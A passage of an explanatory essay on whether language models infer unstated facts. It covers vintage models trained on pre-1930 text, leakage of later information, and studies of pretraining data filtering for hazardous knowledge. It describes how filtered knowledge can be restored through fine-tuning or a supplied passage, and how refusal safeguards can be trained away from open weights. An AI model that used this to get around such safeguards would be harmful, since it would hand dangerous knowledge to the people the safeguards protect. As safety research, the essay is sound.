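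Single forecasts are less useful because the lucky ones are easy to notice. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that talkie predicted that another world war would begin in 1936, only three years early, but also that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999.

### Discoveries from evidence in the prompt

Hla's experiment, Machina Mirabilis, came closer to what Hassabis described. Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of phenomena that physicists of the time could observe, hoping it would produce ideas from quantum mechanics and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also included the thought experiment that later helped Einstein towards general relativity, in which a person in a closed lift cannot tell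 gravity from acceleration.

When prompted about the photoelectric effect, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses. 张 considers this close to the idea of light quanta, but reports that the model failed in most cases. It could produce plausible-sounding physics, but its output usually imitated the language of old texts without reflecting an understanding of how the phenomena were related.

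The answer about pulses is difficult to judge. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, so the idea that light comes in separate pieces was already in print before 1900. A model that gives many answers will sometimes produce something similar, and a grader who knows what Einstein discovered may read too much into it. Einstein's explanation of 1905 was more specific. The energy of the fastest electrons is

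E = hf − W,

where f is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant and W is the energy it takes to free an electron from the metal. Brighter light of the same frequency therefore releases more electrons, but their maximum energy stays the same.

A stricter test would ask the model what happens when the light gets brighter or its frequency changes. Researchers could also mix these answers with the model's answers about unrelated experiments, without telling the graders which were which. If phrases like "independent pulses" appeared just as often in the unrelated answers, those phrases would be weak evidence that the model had inferred anything from the experiment. The prompt about the lift has the further problem that it gives the model much of the insight Einstein had to find for himself.

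The Python test by Levine and colleagues also puts the evidence in the prompt. The old text contains no Python, so they gave the models several example programs before each problem. Each model had 100 attempts per problem and needed only one correct attempt. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts would solve the problem 87% of the time. Even so, the models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts, though the old-text models improved slowly with size.

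All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest this shows an understanding of inverse functions, but with 100 attempts, a model might also find the answer by copying the example and varying a symbol. Either way, the result shows what a model can do with evidence it has just received, but doesn't show what it inferred during pretraining.

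### Leakage and other problems

Talkie correctly names Franklin D. Roosevelt when asked who was president in 1936, and lists several New Deal laws. A well-informed reader in 1930 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but could not have known about the Agricultural Adjustment Act. Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to imperfect filtering of the training text. 张 reports that the model can also sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

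Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later information in TypewriterLM to library dates. A series such as a journal may be dated by the year it began, so later volumes can pass the filter. One leak was the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, which probably came from a volume in a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. The other, in an earlier version of the model, was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and its likely source was the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Modern library stamps and editors' notes can also add later information to old books.

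The low recall rates for later events can understate how much later text leaked into the training data. TypewriterLM recalled about one of the 1,168 later events by the strict standard, but only 6.2% of earlier ones. If it recalled leaked events at that second rate, one success would imply that about 16 were in its corpus. The true number could be higher, because a leaked event may appear in only one or two documents and be harder to learn. Talkie's strict score for later events was zero, even though it had learned about the Roosevelt presidency.

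Old text has to be transcribed from scans, and transcription errors may make inference harder. If the software misreads a person's name in half of the documents, a model may fail to connect the facts about that person. Newer AI systems could transcribe the scans more accurately, but Yakura and colleagues note that the developers of talkie avoided them because these systems can insert modern facts into the text. This precaution against leakage may leave the model with worse evidence.

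Post-training could also give a model hints of later physics, even if its pretraining text were clean. According to Luo and colleagues, modern models wrote the example answers for GPT-1900, and other projects used modern models to score answers during training. This matters because the post-trained versions are usually the ones that answer questions well. Talkie recalled 2.9% of earlier events before post-training and 34.5% afterwards. Some of that gain presumably comes from learning how to answer questions, and it is hard to tell how much, if any, comes from modern knowledge.

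For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues restricted the answers in the post-training data to words from an old source passage and a short list of common function words. However, Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked. In the evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, another modern model, graded the answers and selected events that it could recall, so the results favour events that are well known today.

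### Conclusions held in the weights

Luo and colleagues already ask questions about later events without supplying any evidence. But they count every correct answer as leakage, which is reasonable for events that nobody could have worked out in 1913. A test of inference needs questions whose answers the old text implied but did not state.

The cutoff date itself might be one such fact. It determines which years appear throughout talkie's corpus, although presumably no document there states that the collection ends in 1930. Futurism quotes Duvenaud as saying that, as far as the developers can tell, the model cannot work out its own cutoff. The remark is informal, and the model may have learned more than it can report. Researchers could give the untuned model the opening of a newspaper's date line and look at the probability it assigns to each year. If the probabilities fell sharply after 1930,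 the model would have learned the cutoff well enough to predict dates, even if it could not name the year, much as GPT-4 could bet on a biased coin without stating the coin's exact bias.

Unsigned magazine articles would allow a larger test. Victorian magazines published thousands of them, and 20th-century scholars identified many of the authors from publishers' records and private letters. An article's style and opinions were often clues to its author, whose signed work was also in print before 1913. The author's identity affects the wording of a whole article, so it should be much easier to infer than a broken lift.

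Researchers would first discard any article whose title appears together with its author's name in the old text, since many writers later reprinted their essays under their own names. They would then leave a random half of the remaining articles out of the training corpus, but keep the magazines' tables of contents so that every title stayed in it. After training, they would give the model only a title and ask it to choose the author from five regular contributors to the same magazine.

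The model's accuracy on the half left out would show how often it can guess the author from the title alone, since an article about glaciers may have an obvious candidate. Leaked statements of who wrote an article should be about equally common for both halves, so if the model did better on the articles it had trained on, it must have learned something about their authors from the text. With 2,000 articles in each half, the gap between 25% and 30% accuracy would be about three and a half times its standard error.

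To check that the model is not just comparing remembered texts when asked, researchers could test, as with the hotel reviews, whether it can name the author of an article it can neither continue nor summarise. They could also put the full text of a left-out article in the prompt to see whether the model can identify an author when given the evidence directly.

Researchers could run a cheaper but weaker version of this test with existing models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of models with different cutoffs, including Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could look for conclusions whose evidence appeared in print several years before anyone stated them. If models with cutoffs in that interval answered correctly and earlier models did not, that would suggest inference. Later models may also answer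 more questions correctly for other reasons, so the researchers would need to compare the results with those on similar questions for which no new evidence had appeared. The largest of these models have only about four billion weights, so a failure would be weak evidence about the systems people use today.

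## Removing knowledge from training data and predicting what remains

Developers sometimes want to keep a single subject out of a model's training data, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They usually filter the data by finding documents on that subject and deleting them before pretraining. But a developer who deletes every statement of a fact can be confident that the model lacks it only if the model can't infer it from the remaining text.

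### Statements and hints

*Connecting the Dots* opens with this concern. A developer might delete every sentence that states a hazardous fact but leave descriptions of ordinary procedures that make sense only if the fact is true. A model could combine these descriptions to infer the fact. Someone checking the data would not find it stated, and the model could use it without ever writing it out.

One task in the paper, on parity, resembles a censored corpus. Treutlein and colleagues gave several variables hidden values of 0 or 1, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on items that reported only whether the sum of a few variables was odd or even. The training data contained no questions about the value of a single variable. With up to 32,000 relevant items, the model assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct values, compared with 50% for guessing.

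Every parity item depends on the hidden values, but for a real fact, the filter affects how much of the remaining text depends on the fact. A filter that deletes only explicit statements leaves the hints, so inferring the fact would still help a model predict the text. A filter that deletes the whole subject also removes most of the hints, leaving little text that the fact would help predict. The wider filter protects better against a model learning the fact, but it is a poor test of whether models can infer facts from hints.

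### Scores after filtering

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came in a separate stage with more scientific text and worked questions. They filtered out a branch of biology that experts had chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Their strong filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the last.

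The researchers tested the models in two formats. In the first, the model chose among four answers shown together. In the second, the researchers scored each answer separately and took the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a small language model to score each document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They deleted documents that scored above a threshold and drew on a larger pool to keep the number of documents the same. They describe the model they trained on the filtered data only as medium-sized and do not say what share of the data they removed.

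| Experiment | Unfiltered | Filtered | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, four options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 25% |

Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance. Two thirds of that part remained after filtering, compared with 58% in the first row and none in the second. General knowledge declined little in either study. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, the strong filter lowered the score from 44.9% to 43.2%.

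Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from training data while trying to preserve knowledge of the rest of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. Filtering tokens let them remove a medical sentence from a news story and keep the rest. In tests on a model with 521 million weights, they varied the share of removed tokens between 3% and 50%. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. At their main setting, the largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American licensing exam, well below the unfiltered model.

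In a later experiment, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also filtered medical text, but interspersed ordinary pretraining with steps that adjusted the weights to make medical text harder to predict. Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned models with a billion weights on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This took over 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. Filtering may therefore leave behind something that helps a model relearn the subject, although the added steps could also slow relearning by making the weights harder to train.

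### Why low scores count against strong inference

If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its score will be

score = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 0.25)/0.75.

O'Brien and colleagues scored the answers separately and found that, by this measure, the unfiltered model had learned about 15% of them and the filtered model none. With 1,076 questions, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the filtered model is unlikely to have learned more than about 3%. Its training data still included hundreds of billions of tokens, with a good deal of general science among them. If weak hints in such text were enough to reconstruct a subject, the model should have recovered some of the answers.

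The filtered models also seem to lack the knowledge, rather than merely fail to show it. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models that had learned the subject and then had it suppressed after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the suppression but had no such effect on the filtered models, which also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the deleted kind of text. However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the safe text that remains can still support a filtered task, and that the speed of relearning does not cleanly measure what filtering removed.

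Rathi and Radford's results on model size support the same conclusion. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion weights, the unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 as much computation as the filtered one. This gap grew with model size, but it should have shrunk if larger models were much better at inferring the missing information from other text. The filtered models still improved at predicting medical text as they grew, though more slowly than unfiltered models, and some of that improvement could come from inference.

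### Why they do not settle the question

The strong filter deleted far more than statements of the tested facts. On labelled documents, its list of terms caught 98% of those on the target subject, but between 42% and 56% of everything it flagged was about something else, and that share was probably higher in the web corpus. O'Brien and colleagues also passed the flagged documents to a classifier and removed only those it rated at least 50% likely to be on the subject. This removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the list alone removed. Most of the text the strong filter deleted was therefore probably related biology, where the best hints to those facts would have been.

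Another version of the filtering partly answers this objection. The classifier reviewed the flagged documents at both stages, and those it rated very unlikely to be on the subject were restored to the training data, which roughly halved the deletions in the final stage. The resulting model scored 35.3% with the options shown and 25.7% without, almost the same as before, so restoring some related text did not bring back the knowledge. But the classifier was set to delete anything doubtful, so the most informative hints may still have been missing.

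The experiment also provides little evidence about large models. By the formula above, the unfiltered model had learned only about 15% of the answers from text that stated many of them outright. A model that fails to learn most stated facts is unlikely to infer unstated ones. *Connecting the Dots* also found a clear improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on this kind of task.

The filtered model still scored 35.4% when shown the answer options, but elimination, rather than inferred knowledge, could account for most of its score above chance. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly when shown only the options. Their figures imply that those three models would still have answered between 27% and 34% of the remaining 868 correctly in the same way, though the comparison is loose because they were much larger than the filtered model. O'Brien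 and colleagues also trained some filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject, and this often raised the scores. They suspect that the false text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

A test can also miss partial knowledge, as when GPT-4 could bet on a biased coin but not state its bias. Rathi and Radford used probes to look for similar partial knowledge. Their filtered models could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as unfiltered ones, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. They think the filtered models were mainly separating words seen in training from unseen words, which would not be medical knowledge.

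If a model still knows something that was filtered from its training data, missed documents are a simpler explanation than inference. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling at scale as the main difficulty for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues started with about 410 million pretraining documents. If roughly 0.94% of those were on the filtered subject, a filter that caught 98% of the relevant documents would still miss nearly 80,000. Models can also learn from short fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages.

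A cleaner experiment would train three models: one on the full corpus, one without the statements of certain facts, and one without either the statements or the text that depends on them. If the second model knew more than the third, the dependent text would explain the difference. Rathi and Radford made a partly similar comparison using two versions of their filter. In one, the model could still read the medical tokens as context for later words but was never trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder hid the tokens. Relearning medicine took about four times as much text after the second version. The model therefore seems to have learned something from medical text even when it served only as a clue to other words, although Rosati and colleagues' caution about relearning speed applies here. However, the clues in this case were the medical sentences themselves, which a developer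 would normally delete.

### A prediction for 400 hotels

Suppose a developer wants to predict whether a model knows which 200 of 400 hotels had a broken lift one summer. A search of the corpus finds no explicit statement that any named hotel's lift was broken. For each hotel, the corpus contains about thirty reviews with weak hints, such as complaints about the stairs or praise for the lift-free walk to the beach. It also contains a property register that gives each hotel's building number and a city repair list that gives the state of the lift in each numbered building, so the answer can be derived in two steps.

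The three explanations for an unstated fact lead to different predictions. Each prediction here considers one explanation alone and assumes that a model that doesn't know the fact guesses right half the time.

If the model learned the answer for 60% of the hotels from statements the search missed, and guesses the rest with 50% accuracy, it will answer 80% correctly (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). It will score the same if it instead inferred those answers from the reviews during training. In both cases the answers are already in the weights, so writing out steps adds little accuracy.

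The forecast for inference at answer time is lower. Suppose the model can recall each of the two records for 60% of the hotels, independently. It can then recall both for 36%. If it always combines them correctly when it can write out its steps, and guesses with 50% accuracy on the remaining hotels, it will score 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, or 68%. If it combines them only half the time without steps, it will score 59%.

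| Explanation | Direct question, no steps | Chain of thought allowed | Probe on the hotel's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in a document the search missed | 80% | about 80% | up to 80% |
| Inferred at answer time | 59% | 68% | about 50%, unless the probe adds up hints |
| Inferred during training | 80% | about 80% | up to 80% |

With 400 hotels, a nine-point gap between the first two columns would be about 2.7 times its standard error, enough to suggest that the model works out the answer when asked. A real model might also reason from some reviews it had memorized, which would widen the gap.

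If the model has stored traces of several complaints about a hotel but never combined them, a probe trained on the right answers could combine them itself and infer the hidden fact. It is better to train the probe on other hotels, whose lifts the corpus describes openly, and then apply it to these 400. If the probe still works, the model probably represents the hidden fact in the same way as a stated one.

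None of the three tests distinguishes the first row from the third. To tell them apart, a developer has to either find the missed statement in the data or delete the reviews and retrain the model. The developer needs a better search if a statement was missed, but a wider filter if the model inferred the fact from the reviews.

### What data records can show

Before any test, the developer in this example knows that the corpus contains thirty hints, one derivation and no known statement of the fact for each hotel. Given only that information, the model could score anywhere from 50% to 80%. A record of the training data therefore does not set an upper limit on what a model knows about a fact with many consequences. It does not set a lower limit either, because models fail to learn many things that their documents state. In experiments by Gu, Lyu and colleagues, for example, small models failed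 to learn invented biographies that made up less than a certain share of the corpus.

Records are much more useful for arbitrary facts. Suppose a company chose an eight-digit door code at random, the developer has deleted every copy, and no remaining document depends on the code. A model of any size then has one chance in 100 million of guessing it, so the record is enough to show that the model doesn't know the code. The same holds for many passwords and private telephone numbers. Records are less useful for scientific facts, because these affect what people observe and write about in many other fields.

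A developer with the full corpus can count how often a fact is stated, in how many wordings, and how many linked facts appear, and use these counts to decide what to test first. An outside auditor usually has far less information. Anthropic describes the training data for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic data from other models, and says it used deduplication and classification to clean and filter the data. An auditor can learn from this description that some filtering took place, but can't work out whether the model knows a particular fact. The developer also has to filter the synthetic data, because the model that wrote it may have trained on documents that the developer later deleted.

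Developers therefore have to measure the trained model. The most useful comparison is an unfiltered model of the same size, because without it a low score could come from either the filter or a weak model. The hotel example suggests asking each question with and without written reasoning steps, and the results of O'Brien and colleagues suggest scoring answers without showing the model the answer options. Both checks matter more as models improve, since newer models can chain more facts together before writing anything.

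### The case for filtering and its limits

Supporters of filtering first point out that the alternatives work badly. EleutherAI, which led the *Deep Ignorance* study, argues in a blog post of the same name that refusal training and input screening only suppress knowledge, and that the many successful attempts to get around these measures show that they are fragile. Such measures are at best plausible when the developer controls all access to the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the refusals away. Rathi and Radford agree that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

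O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering fails for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, but works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is "precise in nature and arises only from a small subset of training documents". According to the scattered-hints argument, models can also infer such knowledge from hints spread across many other documents. So far the scores favour O'Brien and colleagues, at least for small models and detailed facts. A small subset of documents seems less likely to hold all the evidence for a broad principle that shapes a whole field.

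Some arguments that filtering is insufficient don't depend on inference during training. One is that filtering can also remove useful abilities. Chen and colleagues leave open how far a filter can target harmful information, because general scientific ability has both harmless and harmful uses. A filter broad enough to remove hints of harmful information may also remove what biologists and chemists want from the model, while a narrower one may leave too much in. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a classifier trained to recognise the facts behind a capability will miss text that improves the capability without stating any of them. A broader argument is that people originally worked out every hazardous technique from more basic knowledge, so a capable enough model could do the same. Current models seem more likely to do this through a long chain of thought than to have already stored the result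 during pretraining.

The objection with the most direct evidence is that a model can get the removed information after training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models did well on questions about the filtered subject. Training the models to scramble their processing of such passages helped, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. A model that can search the web may find what the filter removed, whether or not it has inferred it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this could be useful for models whose weights stay private, because a developer could keep the deleted documents in a separate database and let the model consult it only for users the developer trusts.
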